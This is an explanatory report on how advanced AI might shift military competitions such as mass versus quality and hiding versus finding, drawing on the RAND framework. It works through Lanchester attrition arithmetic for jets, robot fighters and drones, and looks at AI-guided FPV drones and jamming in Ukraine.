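# How Advanced AI Could Tilt Military Competitions: Mass and Precision, Hiding and Finding, Attack and Defence

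## The framework: splitting warfare into competitions and asking which side AI helps

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, steer weapons, plan operations and manage supplies. In Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) conclude in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that AI is now central to American warfighting. People still do most of the thinking in such operations, and a larger dispute is over how war would change if machines could do most of it.

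Much of the published debate asks whether AI will transform war, and the answers tend to be sweeping. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human cognition within a decade or less and bring an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought. Such claims are hard to check because they don't specify a weapon, opponent or mission, so almost any battle could count for or against them.

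Part of the trouble is that the word "AI" covers several kinds of system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts military AI by the job it does: supporting decisions, controlling weapons, helping with operations (such as logistics or developing new tactics) and running the bureaucracy. An objection to one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. For example, officers may trust a computer's recommendation too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. This is a serious worry with software that proposes targets, but it has little bearing on a drone that homes in by itself after losing contact with its operator. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on force development in the Biden administration's Pentagon, similarly described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, in an interview with Schneider (*AGI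 and the Future of Warfare*). He thought that anyone looking for the AI equivalent of the stealth bomber was missing the point.

Wood and colleagues want participants in these debates to name the system they have in mind. That works well for equipment already in service but less well for the 2040s, because nobody knows which systems armies will own by then. The other option is to divide up war instead of AI, into competitions such as hiding and finding, because armies will still be trying to hide from one another in the 2040s whatever systems they own.

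### Four competitions and four uses of AI

Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, takes this second route. Burdette and six co-authors wrote the report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with long ties to the US military. They split warfare into "building-block" competitions, meaning lasting contests between two approaches that recur across many kinds of warfare. There are four:

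- quantity and quality
- hiding and finding
- centralised and decentralised command
- cyber offence and cyber defence

A submarine captain and a missile battery commander share almost no equipment, but both spend much of a war trying to stay hidden.

The framework also separates four ways AI can act. *Insight* means drawing conclusions from data, such as spotting a tank in a satellite image. *Autonomy* means that a machine moves or acts with little or no human control. *Management* means coordinating many units and tasks at once, and *decision support* means helping a commander choose between courses of action. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, gave Schneider a very similar list of three. He counted the coordination of forces, which the RAND framework calls management, as part of decision support.

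An analyst then considers how each use of AI would affect each side in one competition at a time. Suppose an armoured brigade is hiding in a forest. Insight helps the searchers, who can check thousands of images for the outline of a vehicle. Autonomy lets them send out more drones than they have pilots, but the brigade can use the same technology to drive empty decoy trucks around. With better management, the searchers can point each satellite at the right place, while the brigade can time its moves for the gaps between satellite passes. Decision support can help the searchers' commander choose where to look next and the brigade's commander choose which units to let the enemy see. The analyst has to judge which of these effects would be larger once both sides had adjusted, do the same for the other competitions, and then combine the answers for a particular campaign. Most of the disagreement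 is about which effects would be larger, which has to be judged from evidence because the framework only identifies the questions.

### What the framework assumes

The RAND framework assumes, rather than predicts, transformational AI, meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, so that human brainpower no longer limits what a military can do. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd explain why RAND takes such premises seriously. They call the timing of AI that matches or exceeds people uncertain, but accept it as a technically credible possibility. They argue that a government that planned on the opposite assumption would risk having no ideas ready if such AI arrived.

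The premise removes the limits of human cognition but leaves those of physics and missing information. *The Next War Will Be Won*, ScienceBlog's detailed account of the RAND report, explains that even a superintelligent machine cannot analyse data it does not have. Joshi's example of a physical limit is that radio waves hardly penetrate water, so underwater drones cannot exchange signals as aircraft do, however good their software is. These limits matter because, if AI could see everything, the finder would win by definition and there would be no competition between hiding and finding left to study.

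It is also the assumption most open to challenge. Horowitz pointed out to Schneider that very capable AI might do science, and might produce better batteries, new ocean sensors, materials that reflect less radar, or even a way round the undersea communication problem. Such advances could overcome the engineering limits of 2026 without changing the laws of physics, though Horowitz also said it is difficult to predict which breakthroughs would come when.

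The framework also assumes that both sides have advanced AI. If only one side had it, that side would gain in nearly every competition, and asking whether AI favours hiding or finding would make little sense. China's plans make the assumption reasonable. In a separate paper on the People's Liberation Army, RAND (2026) describes AI integration as central to "intelligentization", a top priority of Xi Jinping, and links it to the army's goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* instead predicts that superintelligence will give one side a decisive military advantage. That case needs separate treatment because it breaks the assumption.

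The enemy also adapts, which can greatly change the answer to which side AI helps. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a 2021 paper from the Australian Department of Defence, says that machine learning finds objects in a cluttered background better and much faster than people can, but that an opponent can fool it in various ways. The paper calls this "find and fool". An analyst who considered only the finding would conclude that AI helps the side doing the searching.

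The last assumption is a horizon of 10 to 20 years, which gives armed forces time to buy different equipment and reorganise around it. These changes are slow. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks between the Pentagon's call for rapid AI adoption and actual adoption. Over a shorter period, outcomes would mostly reflect those bottlenecks. The drawback of the longer horizon is that no battle fought so far can settle which side AI helps. Evidence from Ukraine or Iran involves weaker AI than the framework assumes, so it shows at most the early direction of change.

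### The three pairings

The RAND paper predicts little change in command, one of the four competitions. It argues that mission command, in which senior leaders set goals and local units decide how to reach them, would survive because front-line units and headquarters would still know different things.

*Mass* is military strength that comes from the number of weapons, sensors or decoys in the field. *Capability* is strength that comes from the quality of each unit. A very capable unit may outperform any single cheap one, but a force with only a few such units loses a larger share of its strength each time one is destroyed. Defence analysts use the word *exquisite* for very capable and expensive systems that a military buys in small numbers. The usual example is the F-35 fighter, which costs about $80 million, according to ScienceBlog. An *attritable* system is cheap enough that its owner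 can afford to lose many.

The *hider* is the side trying to keep its forces from being located, and the *finder* is the side trying to locate them. If a parent is searching a crowded beach for a child in a red hat, the child can take the hat off (concealment) or hand out red hats to ten other children (deception). The parent's best response is to combine clues, such as the hat, the child's height and a familiar voice. Militaries similarly combine data from radar, cameras and intercepted signals into one estimate of what is where, which is called *sensor fusion*. Professional training already uses the hider-finder pairing. In CNA's *The Hunt Wargame Series*, Blue and Red teams fight a "hider-finder battle" that teaches American forces to survive an enemy's surveillance and targeting.

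In the RAND framework, "attack and defence" refers to cyberspace. An attacker looks for a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets someone get in or do damage, and a defender tries to remove such flaws or limit the harm. Defenders have to look for every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Developers can help defenders by writing software that has fewer flaws or patches itself. The *offence-defence balance* describes how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, given similar resources. Scholars also apply the term to land, sea and air warfare.

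### What it means for AI to tilt a competition

AI tilts a competition when it changes the relative cost of the two approaches or their relative chance of success. Suppose an attacker's weapon costs $1 and the defender must spend $10 to stop it, a comparison analysts call the cost-exchange ratio. If AI cuts the defender's cost to $4 and leaves the attacker's unchanged, it has tilted the competition towards defence, but the attacker still spends less on every exchange. A tilt is therefore a direction of change, and who wins also depends on the starting point, the size of each force and the skill of the people in charge. ScienceBlog overlooks this when it says a cheap swarm of robot aircraft beats a smaller and better force "every time". That result comes from the square law, a simple model of attrition, and holds only when the model's assumptions do.

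Burdette and colleagues argue that AI would favour mass over capability, because robots make large forces cheaper. They think it would also favour hiders over finders, if the hiders practise deception. In the long run, it would favour cyber defence, provided that AI tools remove most flaws from software before anyone installs it. They advise the US military to look for ways to use AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

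All of these are claims to test, and other specialists dispute at least two of them. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, expects AI to make the battlefield more transparent and hiding harder. He also expects this to make camouflage and decoys more important, so the two views differ mainly on whether decoys will be enough. On cyber conflict, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that slow human planning now holds attackers back and that capable AI could remove the delay. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examines nine existing arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, assesses how AI would alter each, and finds cyberspace too varied for any single answer. If that is right, RAND's third answer can hold only for some kinds of target and some periods.

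### Where the framework comes from

The framework's oldest root is the debate over revolutions in military affairs. *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (Daniels, 2022) defines such a revolution as a new combination of operational innovation and organisational change, often driven by technology, that makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. The idea grew out of the work of Soviet theorists in the 1980s, who feared that American sensors and precision weapons together would cancel the Soviet advantage in troop numbers in Europe. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, turned this worry into a general way of studying military change, with blitzkrieg and nuclear weapons among its historical examples.

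Precision weapons did so well against Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War that some officials took them for *the* revolution, when Marshall's office had meant one in a series. Many expected technology to clear away the fog of war. Marshall believed that technology makes a revolution possible, but that it happens only when militaries develop new concepts of operation and, often, new organisations. For example, the American and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers and aircraft, but in Daniels's account the Americans gained a decisive advantage from how they organised and used theirs.

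Daniels applied four tests to AI in December 2022 (technology, military systems, operations and organisation) and judged that it was unlikely to reshape military affairs in the near term. The part of that judgement based on immature technology has held up badly. Steckler describes AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones as already reshaping battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East. The part about organisation has held up better, and the RAND paper also calls the use of AI as much an organisational challenge as a technological one. The paper's framework differs from the older one mainly in its question. Analysts who follow Marshall ask whether a revolution is under way, and their answer covers the whole of war. Under the RAND framework, the question is which side AI helps in each separate competition, so the answer can be the attacker in one and the defender in another.

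Much of the framework's content comes from two later ideas. The first is *precise mass*, a term Horowitz coined for large numbers of cheap weapons that are also accurate. For decades accuracy was expensive, so a military had to choose between many crude weapons and a few precise ones. Horowitz argues that practically everybody can now afford precision because of progress in AI and manufacturing and the spread of basic guidance technology.

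The other idea concerns deception. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued in *Military Deception* that AI might help hiders more than finders, through automated deception planners they called "fog of war machines". By contrast, senior American officers in the 1990s and around 2000 had predicted that commanders would soon see everything important on the battlefield. Geist and Blumenthal also argued that deception makes it harder to compare offence with defence. It helps attackers in some circumstances and defenders in others, and where it is widespread, governments may lose the ability to tell which side has the advantage. Edward Geist was later one of the RAND report's seven authors, so its answer on hiding and finding partly develops this earlier argument and should not count as independent support for it.

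### From winning competitions to national power

A country that does well in these competitions can win battles with smaller losses, and its threats and promises of protection are taken more seriously. Horowitz calls this the direct route from a general-purpose technology to national power. The indirect route is through economic growth, which pays for armed forces and much else. In a paper for OpenAI, Jason Pruet and co-authors argue that the indirect route has often mattered more. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation that let ships determine their longitude. European navies could then threaten countries that had been safe from them. According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), the paper concludes that AI will affect international security most by changing the foundations of national power, more than through autonomous weapons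 or cyber operations.

The direct route also has weak points. Horowitz worries that the United States will lead in AI research but adopt the technology slowly, while China gets it later and puts it to use faster. Mass requires factories too, since an American army convinced of the value of cheap drones would still have to get them built. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, thinks much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the severe decline of their defence and industrial sectors.

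The loosest link is between military success and political results. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed again in the war on Iran, even with the help of AI. A bombing campaign can destroy its targets without persuading the opposing government to give in.

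## Jet fighters against Mustangs in 1945, and what the arithmetic says about robot aircraft

The RAND report's argument that AI favours mass over capability starts with the air war over Germany in 1945. The Luftwaffe sent the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter in operational service, against American bombers and their escorts, which were mostly propeller-driven P-51 Mustangs. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team rates the Me 262 as about nine times as lethal as the P-51D Mustang and calculates that three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to beat the jets. The team then applies the same arithmetic to robot aircraft. The result depends on the figure of nine, a simple model of attrition and the price of each aircraft, all of which are open to question.

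### The record of the jets

The Me 262 was about 150 km/h faster than any Allied fighter in Europe and carried four 30 mm cannon. Price's *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter* shows how little Germany gained from it. By the end of April 1945 the Luftwaffe had accepted more than 1,200 of the jets, but its front-line units never had more than about 180 at once. Their busiest day was 31 March, when they flew 58 sorties (flights by a single aircraft). They probably shot down 16 aircraft that day, their best score of the war, and lost four of their own. Those 16 aircraft were less than one per cent of the Allied force over Germany.

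Results varied from day to day. On 18 March, 37 jets took off to meet a raid on Berlin, and 28 reached the fight. German pilots claimed to have shot down 13 aircraft, although American records show only eight bombers lost, and the Germans lost two jets. On 10 April, 55 jets took off against more than 2,000 bombers and escorts. They shot down ten bombers and seven escorts, but the Germans lost 27 jets and 19 pilots.

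Accounts of 10 April differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *April 10, 1945* puts German losses at 30 of 50 jets. A reply in J.Marston's forum thread *I need information about the 1945 april 10 'the jet massacre'* quotes a book that credits American fighter pilots with 21 jets. The book gives the number of jet sorties as 55 in one passage and 76 in another.

The jets were most vulnerable near their own airfields, because they were slow at take-off and landing and their engines gained power too gradually for a quick escape. In October 1944 Lieutenant Urban Drew circled above the base at Achmer in a Mustang, waited for two jets to leave the runway and shot both down before they reached fighting speed. Many of the jets lost on 10 April 1945 were returning to base short of fuel. Standing patrols over airfields require many aircraft, and the Americans had enough for Mustang pilots to attack when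 the jets had lost their advantage in speed.

The German jets also had problems that had little to do with the Mustangs. Germany was short of the nickel and chromium needed for heat-resistant steel, and the engines had a nominal life of only 25 hours. Walther Hagenah, who flew the jet, remembered that ground school lasted one afternoon and that fellow pilots had about a hundred hours of total flying time. Price concludes that an air force's fighting power depends on how many aircraft it can support in action rather than how many it owns.

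### Where a figure like nine comes from

Lethality here means the number of enemy aircraft that one aircraft destroys per unit of time. Nobody has good timings for the combats of 1945, but kills per sortie are a rough substitute, and the published counts are enough to check the figure of nine.

On 10 April, 55 jets shot down 17 aircraft, or 0.31 per jet. About 900 American fighters shot down 21 jets, or 0.023 per fighter. By this measure, the jet was 13 times as lethal. But ten of the jets' 17 kills were bombers, which are easier to hit than fighters, and leaving them out cuts the ratio to 5.5. If the jets flew 76 sorties instead of 55, the two ratios drop to 9.6 and 3.9. The same calculation for 18 March, when 632 fighters escorted the bombers, gives a ratio of 68.

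Nine is therefore a plausible value from a very wide range. The figure of 68 is so high mainly because most of the escorts never came near a jet but still count as sorties without a kill, which makes the Mustang look less lethal than it was. Poor German training, by contrast, makes the jet look less effective than it was, because well-trained pilots would have achieved more with it.

The RAND analysts treat nine as probably about the best any side could achieve against a sophisticated opponent of similar standing, but a single aircraft in the last weeks of a lost war is weak evidence for a general limit. Other analysts have used larger figures. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses an earlier RAND study of air combat with China in which the American F-22 fighter had an advantage of 27 to 1.

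### The square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, and M. Osipov, a Russian, independently worked out the standard model of attrition during the First World War. It assumes that every unit on each side can fire at any unit on the other, and that when a target is destroyed, the shooter moves on to another.

Let F be the number of fighters still flying and D the number of drones. Each fighter destroys *a* drones per minute and each drone destroys *b* fighters per minute. The losses are then:

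dD/dt = −aF

dF/dt = −bD

Multiply the first equation by bD and the second by aF. Both right-hand sides become −abFD, so the left-hand sides must be equal:

bD × dD/dt = aF × dF/dt

The left side is half the rate at which bD² changes, and the right side is half the rate at which aF² changes. The two quantities therefore fall at the same rate, and the difference between them stays constant. The side that starts with the larger quantity still has aircraft when the other has none. A force's strength is thus the lethality of its units multiplied by the square of their number, which is known as the *square law*.

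The ratio a/b, written *k*, is how many times as lethal a fighter is as a drone. The drones win if D² is greater than kF², which means they must outnumber the fighters by a factor of more than the square root of k. When k is 9, that factor is 3, so a ninefold edge in lethality makes up for only a threefold disadvantage in numbers.

This is because extra numbers help in two ways. A force that doubles in size fires twice as many shots, and it also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets, so each aircraft lasts longer. Doubling each aircraft's lethality doubles the number of effective shots but doesn't spread the enemy's fire.

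In the RAND example, 950 drones fight 300 fighters that are nine times as lethal. The square of 950 is 902,500, and nine times the square of 300 is 810,000. The square root of the difference, 92,500, is about 304, which is the number of drones left when all the fighters have been destroyed. Fighters of this kind would kill nine aircraft for every one lost, as ScienceBlog describes, only against a force of equal size. Against 950 drones, they begin by destroying 2.8 for each fighter lost. That ratio falls as fighters are lost, and it averages less than 2.2 over the whole battle.

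Modest changes in the numbers would also reverse the result. With 850 drones instead of 950, the fighters win and 99 of them survive. If the fighters were 11 times as lethal as the drones instead of nine, they would beat all 950 drones and have 89 aircraft left. The 1945 figures allow a lethality ratio anywhere from four to 13 on a single afternoon, so a confident forecast of this battle isn't possible.

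### Adding money

Suppose the better aircraft costs *r* times as much as the cheap one. A government can then buy *r* times as many of the cheap aircraft for the same money, and by the square law, the cheaper fleet has the advantage if *r*² is greater than *k*.

By this test, jets were better value than Mustangs in 1945. Prices in wartime marks and dollars convert only roughly, but if a jet cost about 1.5 times as much as a Mustang, the break-even value of k was 2.25, well below the jet's rating of nine. To field three Mustangs for every jet, the United States had to spend twice as much as Germany, which it could easily afford. The Mustangs' victory is therefore evidence that a richer country can win with numbers, but little evidence that numbers are the cheaper way to win.

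The choice was less clear by the 1980s, when the United States could buy three light F-5 fighters for the price of one F-15. At that ratio the break-even k is nine, so an F-15 had to be more than nine times as lethal as an F-5 to be the better purchase. But the purchase price doesn't include pilot training, and three F-5s need three trained pilots.

Robot aircraft could change the result. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team estimates that a J-20, China's most advanced fighter in large-scale service, costs 4.7 times as much as a drone roughly similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. The square of 4.7 is about 22, so a J-20 would have to be about 22 times as lethal as a drone to match an equal budget of drones. If nine times is the ceiling, no J-20 could do it. At those prices, the 950 drones in the example would cost about as much as 202 J-20s, or two thirds of what the losing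 side spent.

History Guild argues that buying more F-22s is the wrong response to a large Chinese fleet, because China doesn't need aircraft as good as the F-22. It can spend each extra sum on quality or numbers, whichever narrows the gap more cheaply, until the gap is small enough for numbers to decide the outcome.

### What AI changes in the sums

A crewed fighter carries an ejection seat, life support and a cockpit, which add weight and cost. Its pilot must also fly regularly in peacetime, which uses fuel and spare parts and wears out the aircraft. AI removes the pilot from the aircraft. The RAND team expects that an air force could treat such drones more like missiles, storing them for years and testing one occasionally. The gap in lifetime cost would then be wider than the gap in purchase price, which means a larger r in the model.

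Replacing losses would also be easier. An F-35 takes more than 40,000 hours of labour to build, according to *Beast in the Machine* (Dougherty, 2026). A new pilot takes years to train, and Germany ran short of competent pilots well before it ran short of jets. An air force with AI pilots could copy the software into every aircraft it built.

Expensive fighters can also fly without a pilot, though, and the 300 fighters in the RAND example are autonomous. If AI could have flown the Me 262, it would have helped Germany, which had hundreds of idle jets, more than the Americans, who had plenty of trained crews. AI favours mass only if removing the pilot cuts the cost of a cheap aircraft by a larger share than it cuts the cost of an expensive one. That seems likely for a simple drone, because a cockpit and a trained pilot would make up a large part of its cost. It is less likely for a drone with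 the same radar, stealth coating and engines as the fighter it faces.

AI could also change lethality. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) used a standard Pentagon combat simulator to train software by trial and error on simplified missions against surface-to-air missiles. The simulated strike aircraft learned to work together with jammers and decoys. Such teamwork would raise the value of having many aircraft. But the training was inefficient, and the software sometimes lost what it had learned. The researchers also found very little real data to learn from, because few air forces have flown such missions and nearly all the recorded ones succeeded. Algorithms have improved a lot since 2020, but data from real air battles is still scarce.

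### AI pilots and the price of uncrewed fighters

AI pilots have moved from simulators to real aircraft. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held a simulated contest in which software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The software had perfect information about where its opponent was, which no real pilot has. In December 2022 AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in September 2023 it flew dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A didn't have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA has not said which side won.

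These flights showed that AI can control a fighter safely in close combat. Most modern air combat happens at longer range, where detecting the enemy first and having the longer-range missile matter more. Two tests in late 2025 were closer to these conditions. Turkey's uncrewed Kızılelma and Boeing's Australian-developed MQ-28 each shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile. The targets did not shoot back, so neither test gives a value for k.

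The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. Its first two prototypes, from General Atomics and Anduril, flew in August and October 2025. Frank Kendall, who was Air Force secretary until January 2025, expected the aircraft to cost about $25 million to $30 million each. An F-35 costs about $80 million, roughly three times as much, so the break-even k is about nine, which is also RAND's estimate of the highest lethality advantage anyone could achieve. At this price, mass and capability are roughly tied, and RAND's stronger result requires a drone that is cheaper relative to its opponent.

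### When numbers count for less

The square law holds only if every aircraft can fight at once. If they fight one at a time, the waiting drones add no firepower, and the side with better aircraft loses one for every k it destroys. Under this *linear law*, also Lanchester's, a side's strength is its lethality multiplied by its number of aircraft, without squaring that number. Beating the 300 fighters would now take 2,700 drones, and 950 drones would destroy only about 106 fighters before running out.

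The cost test changes as well. With equal budgets, mass now wins only if r is greater than k, so no squaring helps the cheap aircraft:

| Comparison | Price ratio (r) | Break-even k, square law | Break-even k, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me 262 and P-51D | about 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| F-35 and Collaborative Combat Aircraft | about 3 | 9 | 3 |
| J-20 and Valkyrie-like drone | about 4.7 | 22 | 4.7 |

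At a ninefold difference in lethality, the Valkyrie-like drone is the better purchase under the square law but the worse one under the linear law. Real battles probably fall between the two. If strength grows with numbers raised to some power between one and two, the drones are the better purchase only when that power is above about 1.4.

The battle of 10 April 1945 can't show which law is right, because the American escorts outnumbered the jets by about 16 to 1 and the jets would have lost under either law. Evidence from other battles is mixed. In 1954 J. H. Engel found that the square law closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes later tried the laws on daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes, and none fitted well or did consistently better than the others. Those were all ground battles, which may be a poor guide to air combat. Many US Army simulations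 still use Lanchester's equations, partly because they are simple and nobody has found an obviously better replacement.

AI might bring air combat closer to the square law. Human pilots in a crowded fight lose track of one another, and several may chase the same target while leaving other enemies unengaged. Software that shares data across hundreds of drones could assign each one a different target. The drones would need communications that still work when enemy fighters try to jam them.

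### Stealth, missiles and bases

The square law also assumes that both sides can see what they're shooting at, which may not hold when one side has stealth. If the fighters can pick out individual drones but the drones can only fire into the area where the fighters might be, the drones score fewer hits as the number of fighters falls. The second equation becomes dF/dt = −cFD, where *c* is the rate at which one drone's blind fire destroys each fighter present. Solving it with the first equation shows that the drones win only if cD²/2 is greater than aF.

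For 950 drones against 300 fighters, the fighters can now win if they start out more than five times as lethal as the drones, compared with ten times under the ordinary square law. Blind fire rarely hits anything, so the real ratio could be far above nine. The competition between mass and capability therefore depends partly on the one between hiding and finding. If many drones with different sensors can locate a stealthy aircraft together, the square law applies again.

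Firing first can have a similar effect. Dougherty expects precise weapons to make the opening shots of a battle decisive, since most will hit. If each of the 300 fighters launches two missiles before the drones can reply, and half of them hit, 650 drones are left. The fighters then win under the square law, with 207 survivors. Lanchester described a steady exchange of fire, but missiles arrive in bursts and defenders can shoot some of them down. Partly for that reason, Wayne Hughes of the Naval Postgraduate School developed a separate model for naval missile battles in 1995.

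Fighters also run out of missiles, which favours the side with more aircraft. Navy Matters' *RAND Air Combat Report* (2014) describes an older RAND scenario over Taiwan in which every American shot destroyed a Chinese aircraft and every Chinese shot missed. The Americans still lost, because they could not get enough aircraft into the air. In Lanchester's model, a side that is never hit can't lose, but the model leaves out how many missiles each aircraft carries and how long it takes to return to base and reload. If 300 fighters carry six missiles each and half the missiles hit, they can destroy 900 drones before going home. A force of 950 drones would then have 50 left to attack tankers and airfields.

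Expensive aircraft are also vulnerable at their bases. A parked fighter can't attack anything but costs as much to replace as one in the air, and Allied attacks destroyed many Me 262s before they ever got off the ground. Dougherty notes that in 2006, students at the Naval Postgraduate School spent a little under $300, not counting the explosive, to build a remote-controlled aircraft for hitting parked planes. Ukraine has since destroyed Russian bombers on the ground with small drones. A Valkyrie can operate without a runway because it takes off from a rail with the help of a rocket, but the larger Collaborative Combat Aircraft can't.

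Range tends to favour the side with the more expensive aircraft. Small aircraft carry less fuel, and a drone that can't reach a battle over the Pacific adds nothing to D². An equal budget buys 4.7 Valkyrie-like drones for every J-20, and three must reach the battle to offset a ninefold difference in lethality. If fewer than about 64% arrive, because of distance, breakdowns or losses on the way, the fighters have the advantage.

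Rising drone prices would use up the same margin. If the drone becomes about 57% more expensive relative to the fighter, the price ratio falls from 4.7 to three and the advantage of mass is gone. Military aircraft prices often rise by more than that, especially when each service asks for a better radar, a longer range and more weapons. The RAND team warns the Pentagon against such requests, because a drone with all of those improvements would be another expensive aircraft that commanders are afraid to lose.

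Cheap drones may also be more useful for supporting fighters than for replacing them. The Mitchell Institute (2020), an air-power think tank, urged the US Air Force to buy them in large numbers but keep its stealth fighters. Because the drones carry modest payloads, it thought they would often be most useful for jamming, surveillance and relaying communications. A drone that jams enemy radar makes enemy fighters less lethal and friendly ones harder to hit, even if it never shoots anything down. A mixed force could therefore do better than either the 950 drones or the 300 fighters, which a calculation that only pits drones against fighters cannot show.

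## Cheap drones in Ukraine: accuracy in large numbers, and the jamming that answers it

Both armies in Ukraine attack with millions of drones that are much cheaper than robot fighters, which no air force has yet used by the hundreds in a battle. Most are *first-person-view* (FPV) drones, small aircraft that carry a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the video through a headset and flies the drone into its target. They cost $300 to $400 each, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. They partly made up for Ukraine's shortage of artillery shells, and they are the clearest example in use of what Horowitz calls precise mass.

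The square law doesn't carry over from air combat to these drone attacks, because a truck or a trench can rarely shoot down many of the drones attacking it. The expected number of hits is the number of drones multiplied by the share that succeed. Figures for the number of drones are plentiful, but the success rate is much harder to establish.

### Production and losses

Ukraine built about 800,000 drones of all kinds in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, 2026). In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky put output at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Most of these are FPV drones. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026 (Charter 97,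 *Украина резко нарастила производство FPV-дронов*, 2026). Russia may be making nearly as many. Ukraine's General Staff believes that Russia planned more than 7 million for 2026, 3 million more than in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, 2026).

Ukraine's forces received 3 million FPV drones in 2025, or 250,000 a month, according to *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025). An FPV drone normally destroys itself when it attacks, so deliveries are a better guide to losses than the figure of 10,000 drones a month often given in older accounts of the war. Breaking Defense (2025) still quoted that figure in March 2025, when it was already out of date. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research institute, estimated that a brigade used several hundred drones a month but needed about 2,500.

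Some of the drones cost far more than an FPV. Ukraine set aside about €30 billion for 9 million drones in 2026, or roughly €3,300 each (Kryzhanivska, *Ukraine Drone Brief*, 2026). The average is presumably that high because the total includes long-range models and other large aircraft.

### How an attack works, and where jamming breaks it

An FPV attack usually has four steps:

1. A reconnaissance drone finds a target, and its crew passes the position to an attack team.
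2. The pilot flies the FPV drone towards that position, sending commands by radio and receiving live video.
3. The pilot recognises the target in the video and begins the final approach.
4. The drone hits the target and its charge explodes.

The radio link has to work until the drone reaches its target. A jammer breaks it by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, describes two kinds of Russian jammer. Portable ones protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and large ones with their own generators cover much wider areas. Even the portable kind is effective, because a drone flying at 100 km/h needs about 11 seconds to cross 300 metres, and a truck at 50 km/h moves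 150 metres in that time.

Attacks also fail for reasons other than enemy jamming. Hills and buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. The video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, and tired or inexperienced pilots make mistakes.

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable instead of by radio, so jammers can't reach them and hills don't block them. The pilot keeps full control until impact. But the drone has to carry the cable, which can snag or break and limits its range. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) estimated in April 2026 that 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's used fibre-optic control.

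AI guidance lets a drone fly the last part of its route without the radio link, which remains as weak as before. In the system that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated to CSIS, the pilot finds a truck in the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then tracks the truck from image to image while another flies the drone. The company's TFL-1 module takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to a *Le Monde* report summarised by RBC-Ukraine, so the drone can lock on before it enters a jamming bubble of 200 to 300 metres. The guidance also helps when hills block the signal, the video lags or the pilot is unskilled.

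The tracking software helps less against wide-area jamming, because the pilot still has to see the target before the software can follow it. Some drones have a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed area, in the hope of a clear signal on the other side. The software can usually guide a drone into a tank but not to the tank's weakest spot, so the attack may only disable the tank.

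Drones that choose their own targets don't need a link to an operator. Bondar (2026) concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has probably used one such drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian engineers who examined intercepted V2Us found no parts for communicating with an operator but enough computing power to recognise targets. The drones appeared to use painted markings to keep track of one another. Without a link, an operator can't call off a mistaken attack, and Bondar adds that Russia kept using V2Us despite civilian casualties.

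### What AI guidance does to the hit rate

The best-known figures come from CSIS, whose interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed that AI guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. These are practitioners' estimates, not trial results, and some of the practitioners make the equipment.

Other figures point the same way but rest on little data. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary results from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with The Fourth Law's modules. In the test that *Le Monde* described, all of the first ten launches hit. This is limited evidence, because a drone with a true success rate of 74% would still hit all ten times in about one test in 20.

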